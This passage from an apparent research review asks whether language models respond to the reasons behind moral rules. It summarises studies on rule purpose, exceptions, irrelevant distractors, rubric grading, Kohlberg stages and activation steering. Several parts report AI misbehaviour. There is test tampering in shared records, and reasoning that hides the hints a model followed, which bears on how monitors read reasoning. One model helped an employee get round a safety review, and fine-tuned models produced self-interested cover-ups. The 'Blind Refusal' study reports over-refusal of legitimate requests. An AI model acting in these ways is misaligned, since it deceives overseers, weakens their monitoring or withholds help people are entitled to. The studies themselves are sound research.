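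Training still determines how a model responds to such a record. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It may have recognised that a teammate's success didn't justify the trick, or its training may have made it avoid tampering with tests under any circumstances. Vaid's experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because the reason for the rule against tampering applied in all of them.

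## Whether models' judgments change when the reasons change

A researcher who wants to know whether a model responds to the reason for a rule has to change whether that reason applies and see whether the model's verdict changes too. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because barking disturbs the other diners. The ban covers a silent guide dog, even though the reason doesn't apply to it, but not a squawking parrot that disturbs people just as much as a barking dog. A model that responds to the reason should be more lenient about the guide dog, and stricter about the parrot, than the wording of the rule suggests. It should also ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of the parrot.

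Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues argued for tests of this kind in *Nature* in February 2026. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it based on a model's outputs. The philosopher Joshua May, a coauthor, explained the idea to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. He distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. He doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

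Models' training data already includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want new cases whose superficial features suggest the wrong answer. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son and the son's wife, because the son would then be raising his own half-sibling. The family tree looks like the result of incest, but no relatives have had sex and the child's genetic parents are unrelated. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be responding to the resemblance. An answer that considered whether the son felt able to refuse his father's offer would address a relevant concern.

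Haas and colleagues also propose swapping details in and out of each case. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They want researchers to repeat each case in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether the format was multiple-choice or short-answer. Cultures also differ over some of the considerations that count, and no design removes that difficulty.

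### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The most careful test of this kind asks whether models apply a rule by its wording or by its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used four rules, which banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes from a home and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule came with its purpose and four cases. These are the cases for the restaurant, where the ban was meant to stop noisy interruptions:

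| Who comes in | Breaks the letter of the rule | Goes against its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule. Half of them saw cases that had been online for some time, and the other half saw matched cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. The table shows how many points each kind of violation added to the rating.

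| Violation | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, rated by people | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Letter, rated by the models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Purpose, rated by the models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. The models' ratings on the new cases can't have come from remembering the published answers. People unexpectedly gave the letter slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did all four models, which is hard to explain if the models were reciting answers.

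Nunes and colleagues then tried four newer and cheaper models with different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. These changes shifted the ratings somewhat, but a rule's letter and purpose still affected them under every version. Correlations between the models' average ratings and people's ranged from 0.78 to nearly 1, with a median of 0.91. Giving the models more time to reason made no detectable difference for most, though GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave purpose somewhat more weight.

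This is good evidence that models can use a rule's purpose when they judge a case, but weaker evidence that they can work out the purpose themselves, because every story stated it. The new cases also closely resemble the old ones, with a guide dog changed to a service dog and a monkey to a parrot. People have written a great deal about service dogs in restaurants, so a model that only tracks what people usually say could get that exception right in a story it had never seen. Finally, the question was only whether someone had broken the rule. Louis may well have broken it without doing anything wrong, so a model that gives weight to the rule's wording hasn't necessarily misunderstood its purpose.

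Another of their experiments told models either to reflect or to hurry. People who have to wait 15 seconds before answering rely more on the letter of a rule than people who have to answer within four. The instruction should make no difference to a model that outputs a single number, because it does the same amount of computation either way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave the same answers under both instructions, but Claude 3 Opus said that cases like the service dog broke the rule in 98% of its answers when told to reflect and 89% when told to hurry. The instruction affected all four of the newer models in some way. They may have been imitating hurried people, which would be a reasonable response to a prompt that tells a model it is a participant in a psychology study.

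### Exceptions to familiar and invented rules

People are sometimes right to break a rule. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used 148 short stories to compare models' judgments of when this is so with those of most people. In 66 of the stories, someone wanted to cut in line. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight left in three hours. Another 54 stories were about damage to a neighbour's property.

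The remaining 28 used a rule that the researchers had invented, which makes them the most useful for separating reasons from frequencies. The rule forbids "cannonball" jumps into a summer camp's pool, either because the splashes ruin paintings at a nearby art tent or because the noise distracts the children there. One girl is so small that she makes a big splash but no loud noise. If the rule is meant to protect the paintings, the reason for it still applies to her, and only 32% of people would let her jump. If it is meant to limit noise, the reason does not apply to her. The jump is the same in both versions, and no text written before the study could have reported how often people allow it.

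Jin and colleagues scored models of the time with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises a model for neglecting either of the two answers. Random guessing scored 49. The best existing model, Delphi++, trained on well over a million moral judgments, scored 58. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 54, and 98.5% of its errors were refusals to allow exceptions that most people would allow. Its score rose to 64 when the researchers first asked it what the rule was for, whether the act went against that purpose, and who stood to gain or lose. On the pool stories, even this method scored only 54, compared with 48 for guessing.

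InstructGPT was worst at understanding the rule's purpose. When Jin and colleagues asked about the purpose separately, the model's F1 score was no better than chance, although it did much better than chance at estimating the harm an act would cause. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule and left out the new circumstances. It would not let children jump even when there was no art class to disturb. In stories about bathroom lines, it also tended to give similarly worded stories the same verdict. This tendency was much weaker across the full set of stories.

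InstructGPT is far behind current models, so these scores are out of date. But newer models can also be reluctant to break rules. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave 22 models a choice between following and breaking a moral rule. In the basic scenarios, 19 of them leaned towards following the rule, and newer releases from most companies did so more strongly than older ones. Most models moved towards breaking the rule when the researchers added a good consequence, an emotional element or a personal relationship.

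This flexibility is hard to interpret because a model whose judgments shift in the same direction for all three additions could be weighing each one, or it could be responding to any detail that makes breaking the rule sound more sympathetic. Preventing a serious injury can justify breaking a promise, but a person's tears usually can't. Separating the two explanations would require adding bad reasons that are presented as movingly as the good ones.

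A model can also recognise an exception and still not act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) asked models to help users get round rules that came from an illegitimate authority, were deeply unjust or absurd, or had a justified exception that covered the user. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, even though none raised separate safety concerns. They engaged with the reason the rule didn't bind the user in 57.5% of cases, but this did not reliably lead them to help.

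These refusals don't show that the models failed to grasp the justification. A model has only the user's word that a landlord's rule is illegal or that a medical emergency is real, and developers may prefer a model that refuses too often to one that complies whenever a user tells a convincing story. However, Pattison and Manuali argue that the models' refusals don't depend on their ability to judge whether a rule is legitimate. If so, the ability to see that a justification has lapsed, the first of the five marks of grasp, may have little effect on what a model does.

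In other settings, models readily depart from rules. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes 264 scenarios in which following the stated rule harms someone. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to choose an action at once and then again after reasoning. In the 258 scenarios where its second answer was clear, it had at first followed the rule only 27 times. After reasoning, it still followed the rule in 15 of those 27, took a neutral action in 10, and broke the rule to protect the person in 2. Reasoning seldom moved the model from following the rule to protecting the person, but the model had rarely followed the rule to begin with. These results come from one small model, and scenarios written to make a rule look harmful may also make the expected answer easy to guess.

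The text that models learn from may overstate how closely people stick to rules. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) suggests two reasons why language models acting as judges keep to the formal law more than human judges do. The first is that judges don't always give their real reasons in their written opinions, and textbooks describe judges as simply following the law. A model trained on these texts would learn the official account of how judges decide, without the other considerations that influenced them. The second is that developers have trained models to respect the rule of law. The paper also questions whether human judges are the right standard, because a model that departs from them may be applying the law more faithfully.

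### Permission and custom

Nobody seems to have published a good version of Turiel's test, which asks whether permission would make an act all right, for recent language models. The original questions would be of little use because the answers are in psychology textbooks, so a better version would invent both the acts and the rules. Suppose a school on a ship forbids pupils to ring a brass bell, which is the signal for lunch, and to open a certain valve, which sprays hot water into the cabin below. The captain then permits both. Permission makes it acceptable to ring the bell, but not to open the valve, which would still scald anyone in the cabin. Researchers could then change the story so that the bell releases the hot water instead of the valve, and check whether the model's judgments of the two acts switch.

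*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of negligence, comes closer to separating what is usual from what is justified. Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. One standard way to judge this is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, but people also consider social norms about what others do. The study found that these norms affected people's judgments more than the comparison of cost and harm did. The models showed the same pattern and were even more sensitive to social norms than people were. The comparison of cost and harm also affected the models' judgments, while its effect on people's judgments fell short of statistical significance.

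A model that tracks frequency should respond strongly to social norms, but a model that tracks reasons might too. If every careful driver in a town skips some precaution, it may not be worth taking, and the law allows custom as evidence of reasonable care. The models also responded to the economics, which suggests that they weren't only considering what is usual. To test whether they treat custom as evidence, researchers could add that everyone skips the precaution because of a false rumour. A model that tracks reasons should then give the custom almost no weight.

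### Details that should not matter

The opposite kind of test leaves the reasons alone and changes something irrelevant. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it might excuse a person from ordinary duties. They put these distractors before moral questions from three existing collections and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed.

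In dilemmas with no clear answer, a story changed the probability of a given choice by between 10 and 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The results are more worrying in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, where unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points.

That last figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the moral action by at most 9 points in any model. So roughly 20 points or more of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind, which suggests that the extra text confused this very small model. Emotion had a clearer effect when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to call an act wrong than no story did,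 and 53 points more likely than a neutral story did.

On longer accounts of real quarrels from Reddit, the distractors still changed the verdicts, but in no consistent direction. Pictures had weaker effects than stories. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and neither did reasoning, which Shaw and colleagues tested in only one model. That model's written reasoning hints at what went wrong. After a story about a messy roommate, it suggested that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered what someone in a bad mood was likely to do.

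This looks like predicting behaviour rather than judging it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories of bad experiences often serve in pretraining text to excuse bad behaviour, so a model that continues the text plausibly will behave worse after such a story. The same tendency would make the model good at predicting people. In some psychology experiments, shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, and people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Such findings are disputed, but if they hold, people who know why they should help are, too, influenced by things unrelated to those reasons.

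Three of the four main models had only three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, changed its answers less than the others. Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to larger models.

Much smaller changes can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices between two options were highly sensitive to whether the prompt labelled them "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not stand, because the presentation of the options influenced the answers. A model might still have learned why one option is better, even if the labels affect its answer when the two are close. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging answers across different labels and orders, as Shaw and colleagues did for order.

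Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that models show a stronger bias than people towards inaction in moral decisions. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites this work as evidence that irrelevant factors can change models' judgments. But philosophers dispute whether the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant. Many think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction could reflect a reason. The bias would be easier to identify where the distinction doesn't matter, for example if a nurse can order the right drug either by ticking a box or by leaving it blank.

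### Finding what matters

In most of these experiments, someone had already decided which facts to include. When a story says that a man "stole" a drug to save his wife, the reader can already see what is at stake on both sides. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 studies of models' moral abilities published since 2020. Almost all of them presented cases in which the relevant features already stood out, and only one gave models a raw stream of information to sort through. Only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before judging. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer, often people's own judgments. A model that was good at tracking what most people say would do well on that kind of test.

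*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this preparation helps. The researchers asked six models and a group of laypeople to identify the morally relevant features of a case, say how important each one was and why, reach a conclusion, and list anything else they would need to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas. The second used 12 unpublished ones, with loaded words removed and irrelevant details added.

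With the published dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of the five tasks, and four models were better at identifying the relevant features. With the new ones, none was better at this and three were worse. The scores came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they translate into the chance that a judge would prefer a model's answer to a layperson's:

| Model | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas with irrelevant details |
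|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini were also worse than laypeople at judging how important each feature was. But on the new dilemmas, no model was significantly worse at explaining why the features mattered or at drawing a conclusion. This is consistent with the models' main difficulty being noticing what mattered, although the comparison calls for some caution.

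Kilov and colleagues describe the change as a striking reversal, but the individual gaps are modest and several things changed at once. The new dilemmas were unpublished as well as noisy, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen similar cases. The judges came mostly from North America in the first experiment and from Britain in the second. For each published dilemma, the researchers also chose the best of four to six laypeople's answers, which set a higher standard than an ordinary person would. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople, perhaps because the judges, who were not experts, couldn't recognise a more skilful answer. All six models are now old. Adding the same irrelevant details to half of a set of new dilemmas, and giving both halves to current models, would show how much the noise matters.

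### Listing considerations and weighing them

*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning in models' answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, an expert, usually with a doctorate, wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid. One criterion might be that the answer considers how a patient's family would be affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for something essential. About 39% of the 23,018 criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, and 24% concern how the answer integrates them. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the weighted results give a score. *MoReBench* concludes that even leading models reason incompletely about morality, and that their scores in mathematics and science don't predict how well they reason about it.

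The rubrics are meant to reward good reasoning whatever it concludes. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments of about 500 words for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. So the rubrics didn't favour one side, but even experts trying to write a good answer missed much of what other experts had listed.

Zhu and Lazar draw a similar lesson from the models' scores. The experts had time to list everything that might matter, while a model had to write one coherent answer, and a good answer leaves some things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics too, as the experts had. For 100 of the dilemmas, a judge model then checked how much of each expert's rubric the model's rubric covered.

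| Model | Covered when writing a rubric | Score for an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

The first three rows support the paper's main point. Leading models evidently know most of what philosophers consider relevant, and their lower scores on open-ended answers aren't evidence against this.

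The last four rows cast doubt on how much more the result shows. These models are tiny by current standards, yet they covered 84% of the experts' rubrics on average, only three points less than the leading models. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In open answers, the leading models were ahead by 15 points. If covering a rubric required good moral judgment, a model with three billion parameters should not come so close to Claude Opus 4.6. The simplest explanation is that writing a rubric mostly requires knowing what people usually mention in such cases, which even a small model can learn from text. This fits Croce's argument that knowing the reasons is not enough to grasp a justification.

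Part of the coverage may also come from criteria general enough to fit almost any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected. This could be checked by scoring a model's rubric for one dilemma against an expert's rubric for another. If the model's rubric still covered 60% or 70% of the expert's, the details of each case would explain little of the coverage reported in the table.

Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' did. About four fifths of the extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or the limits of one's knowledge, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions, which is good advice in almost any dilemma. On consequences, harm and benefit, the experts had 917 unique points and the models had 878. The ratio of the models' unique points to the experts' was highest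 for GPT-5.4, which was also used to identify which points were unique.

They also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of them failed this standard, for example by combining several demands or requiring a particular line of argument. After they had models rewrite these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria do seem unfair, but with the rewritten ones Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4 and nearly five points above Claude Sonnet 4. Either good moral reasoning needs much less capability than most people assume, or the rewritten test no longer measures the difficult part of it.

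Zhu and Lazar take the results as evidence that models can weigh considerations as well as list them. They accept that rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning, or whether a model reached its judgment for the right reasons. Their evidence on weighing seems weaker than they suggest. A rubric criterion can require an answer to discuss a trade-off, but when experts can argue well for either side of a dilemma, the score can't show whether the model gave each consideration the weight it deserves.

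*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which five models repeatedly choose the worse of two moral violations. If a model picks cruelty as worse than cheating, and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should also pick cruelty as worse than disloyalty. The test allows for some randomness in the answers, since people aren't perfectly consistent either. A model that fails has no stable ranking of these values, but a model that had only learned how often writers condemn each violation would still pass, because frequencies always form a consistent ranking.

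The property stories that Jin and colleagues used in 2022 suggest a better way to test whether models can weigh considerations. In each story, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking, and Hank can share the money with the neighbour. The offers range from 100 dollars to a million, and the acts from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Many people would let Hank paint the mailbox for a million dollars, especially if the neighbour got a good share, but hardly anyone would let him break all the windows for a hundred. The neighbour's rights, the damage and the money matter in both cases, so a model could list all three and still fail to identify which offers Hank should refuse.

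## Whether the reasons models give are the ones that move them

A model that judges it acceptable for Hank to paint the mailbox for a million dollars, but not to break the windows for a hundred dollars, can usually explain the difference well. The explanation is weak evidence that the model weighed the money against the damage, because training rewards explanations that sound justified regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

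In the text used for pretraining, verdicts and reasons usually come together, so a model learns to follow "wrong" with the reasons writers usually give for condemning such an act, and "fine" with the usual excuses. In post-training, raters and reward models have only the text of an answer to score, so two models that write the same answer get the same score, even if one settled on its verdict before considering any reasons. Haidt argued that people, too, often find their reasons after reaching a verdict.

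Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so this reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt influences the answer directly, the model can write an argument that looks complete but did not produce the answer.

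### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test faithfulness, researchers often take an exam question that a model normally gets right and add a wrong answer to the prompt as a hint, for example in a block of data that looks like an answer key. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on hints, their reasoning mentioned them less than 20% of the time. It also cites work finding that models without training in step-by-step reasoning are even less faithful.

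More recent results differ greatly between models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models difficult science questions that each could usually answer by itself. They measured how often a model that was given a hint chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

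Hidden influence was much rarer when a model had to do a calculation to work out which answer the hint pointed to. Most models then followed the hint without mentioning it about as often as they would have picked that answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such hints often, but nearly always acknowledged them. A model may have to write a calculation down to do it, so the hint shows up in the text. But the influences that would be most troubling in a moral verdict, such as a person's name or the popularity of an opinion, require no calculation.

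Dhoot and colleagues also tested the model OLMo-3 at four points in its training. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed simple hints most often but was most open about doing so. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and described giving in. After DPO, which trains on preference comparisons, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to conceal this. It tended to rework the problem until it reached the hinted answer, then present that answer as its own. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not undo this change. We would expect more concealment if preference feedback rewards answers that sound well argued, but the increase was small and comes from a single family of models.

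Sometimes a model's written reasoning has little effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model. It gave the answer suggested by a hint 95% of the time when it saw the hint, and 37% of the time when it didn't. With the hint present, most of the steps it wrote had no important effect on its answer. Training can probably improve this. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded only for correct final answers often wrote plausible reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A reward designed to make the answer depend on the written reasoning led a model to mention the hint more openly.

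Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. An AI investigator edited each prompt, collected 30 new responses and checked whether the behaviour persisted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30, so the names had misled it. Another model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review, which the investigation traced to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Karvonen and colleagues also applied the method to reasoning models and found natural cases in which the written reasoning did not reveal the real cause.

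Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and programming, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, but the method of Karvonen and colleagues would also work for moral verdicts. Suppose a model's verdict is that Hank must not break the windows, and its stated reason is that the neighbour would have to pay for new ones. A researcher can add that a builder is already due to replace all the windows that afternoon. If the verdict stays the same but the stated reason changes to the neighbour's peace of mind, the cost of the windows probably didn't decide the verdict, or at least not alone.

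### Kohlberg's stages and moral ventriloquism

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how moral reasoning changes as children grow up. In his best-known dilemma, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying, and a drug might save her. The pharmacist charges ten times what the drug costs to make, Heinz can raise only half the price, and the pharmacist won't let him pay the rest later. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug. He sorted their answers into six stages by the reasons they gave, so a yes or a no can appear at any stage.

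In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave this dilemma and five others to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then classified the more than 600 answers by stage. The sample reasons in the table illustrate Kohlberg's scheme, and the percentages come from their study.

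| Stage | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal | Models | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He will be in trouble if he lets her die. | He will go to prison. | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Self-interest | He needs his wife. | Prison would cost him too much. | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Others' approval | A good husband would do it. | His family would be ashamed of a thief. | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Law and duty | He vowed to take care of her. | The law binds everyone. | 10% | 50% |
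| 5. Social contract | Property law exists to serve people, and here it fails them. | People agreed on fair ways to change laws, and stealing is not one of them. | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principle | Any person's life matters more than property. | Others may need the drug as badly, and their lives count equally. | 31% | 5% |

86% of the models' answers fell in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% of people's. Even the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They think models have learned from post-training how a mature moral reasoner talks, without the development that produces such reasoning in people. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas. Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a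 lower stage.

The human percentages are approximate. One source Kasat and colleagues cite for them, the Moral Machine experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not classify their reasons by stage. The models' percentages are uncertain too. A breakdown in their paper shows stage 4 answers only from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each, which would put roughly 98% of all answers in the top two stages. The gap between models and people is probably too wide for either problem to close.

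The use of model judges is a more serious problem. Three of them agreed closely, with average stages between 5.35 and 5.47, but all three had also been post-trained and might give high marks to any answer that mentions dignity and rights. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the highest stages resemble what preference feedback rewards. They did not have people check the classifications.

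I also don't think the similar stages show that models ignore the differences between dilemmas. A stage describes the type of reason, so an answer about a patient's right to the truth and one about saving five lives can both count as stage 5. The models nearly always broke the rule in the dilemmas about a runaway trolley, stolen food and a promise, but nearly always followed it in the one about whether a doctor should tell the truth.

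The mismatch between reasons and choices may come partly from the scoring. In at least one analysis, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice that should accompany stage 5 and 6 reasoning. But a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to know is following a rule for a high-stage reason. Overall, reasons and choices were strongly associated (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 means that one perfectly predicts the other). That counts against a general disconnect between what models say and what they choose, but it doesn't show that the reasons produced the choices, because a model that chose first and then wrote a fitting defence would also produce a strong association.

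The study also does not establish that post-training is the cause, since all 13 models had gone through it. Kasat and colleagues use Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial comparison because its post-training concentrated on programming. They describe its moral reasoning as scoring lower, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The study used only six dilemmas, and several of them are famous. The evidence therefore supports a claim about how models talk, but it does not settle whether moral reasoning produces what they say, which is the facsimile problem.

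Still, models seem to have learned the reasoning people approve of, which is closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one. If they had copied the reasoning most people use, most of their answers would be at stage 4. Preference feedback could easily teach them the approved reasoning, since a rater who would personally argue from law and duty may still prefer an answer about human dignity. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) is consistent with this. It gave models a choice between reporting someone's wrongdoing and keeping silent, and asked what would be right, what a person would do, and what they would decide themselves. The moral values in the models' explanations of their own decisions closely matched those in their accounts of what was right.

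Another possibility is that stage 5 and 6 reasoning is already the most common kind in text about these dilemmas, because philosophers and textbook authors write so much of it. The models could then still be tracking frequency, but among writers rather than people in general. Testing pretrained models and their post-trained versions on unfamiliar dilemmas would help settle this.

An approved style of reasoning can also lead a model to give the wrong reason for a correct verdict. Suppose a man says he doesn't have to return a borrowed ladder because it is Tuesday. His excuse is irrelevant to his duty, not morally wrong. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that when people assessed excuses, the ground they chose most often was irrelevance (37.9%), while leading models (57.0%) and open models (55.8%) most often chose "morally wrong". A model can therefore agree with people that an excuse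 fails and still miss why, which matters when a slightly different excuse would succeed.

### Coherent reasons for breaking norms

Training can also teach a model to justify conduct that most people would condemn. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B, on either rules about fairness and cheating or their opposites. The original rules came from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that draws on Reddit discussions, and another model wrote an opposite rule and action for each one.

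On 1,819 new situations, the original Llama gave a rule and an action that were correct and consistent with each other 90.3% of the time. After training on the opposite rules, it did so 18.9% of the time. In another 63.4% of cases, the retrained model stated a bad rule and then an action that followed from it. This last figure is rough because the two model judges often disagreed about whether a rule and an action were consistent.

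Nguyen and colleagues also gave the models 100 dilemmas in which an AI assistant discovers a secret or a case of favouritism at work. In one, the norm-breaking Llama chose to report that an investigation had found nothing wrong, citing confidentiality and the company's reputation. Human coders read only about 20 answers for each combination of model and instructions, and they classified 85% of this model's reasons (about 17 answers) as self-interested. Qwen changed less and still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time. Pixtral also shifted towards self-interest, but many of its answers were incoherent.

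Changing the system prompt was enough to change the reasons the models gave. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, all the coded answers from the norm-breaking Llama appealed to moral principles. When the prompt encouraged breaking norms, 85% of the answers from the unmodified Llama appealed to self-interest.

The models learned these defences from training examples that were full of self-interested reasoning. Phrases such as "protect reputation" were common in the norm-breaking models' answers, and words common in the training data were generally common in the output. This is a good reason not to infer much from the defences' coherence. A model can learn a norm together with its usual defence whether the norm is good or bad, much as talkie learned how writers before 1931 defended the norm against interracial marriage. Nguyen and colleagues add that a consistent defence of a harmful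 action is harder to challenge than a muddled one.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Since a model's words are unreliable evidence of what moved it, researchers have also looked at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports experiments on seven pretrained models and their seven post-trained versions. The researchers had each model read about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also included breaches of mere social convention. For each concern they calculated a direction in the model's activations:

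*v* = average activation for scenarios about the concern − average activation for the comparison scenarios

They then measured how far the activations for real Reddit posts lay along each direction. In all seven pretrained models, posts that people had labelled with a concern tended to lie further along the matching direction, though the difference was sometimes small. Models therefore seem to form moral concepts from ordinary text, before any rater has judged their answers. Post-training made some of the differences larger and others smaller.

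To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of *v* to the activations while a model filled in a moral questionnaire:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *v*

The questionnaire measures how much someone agrees with general statements, such as that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue. A positive *α* raised the model's score for the concern, and a negative one lowered it. The effect was regular for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

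These interventions show that the directions can change a model's answers, so the directions are more than a by-product of reading moral text. But the interventions don't show that the directions affect its judgments about particular cases, such as whether a service dog may enter a restaurant, which is a very different task from agreeing that care is a virtue. They also don't show whether the model relies on the directions when nobody alters its activations. The same interventions changed answers about political ideology and general values, which could mean that these attitudes share a structure in the model, or that the interventions change what sort of person the model imitates.

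A better test would remove the direction for harm from the model's activations and see whether the model still distinguished the service dog from the noisy dog. An even better test would copy activations from one story into the other and check whether the verdict changed to match. Even a model that represents harm clearly might use that representation only to predict what people usually say about harmful acts.

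Reading activations has not solved the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting activations and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools nearly always detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

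### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

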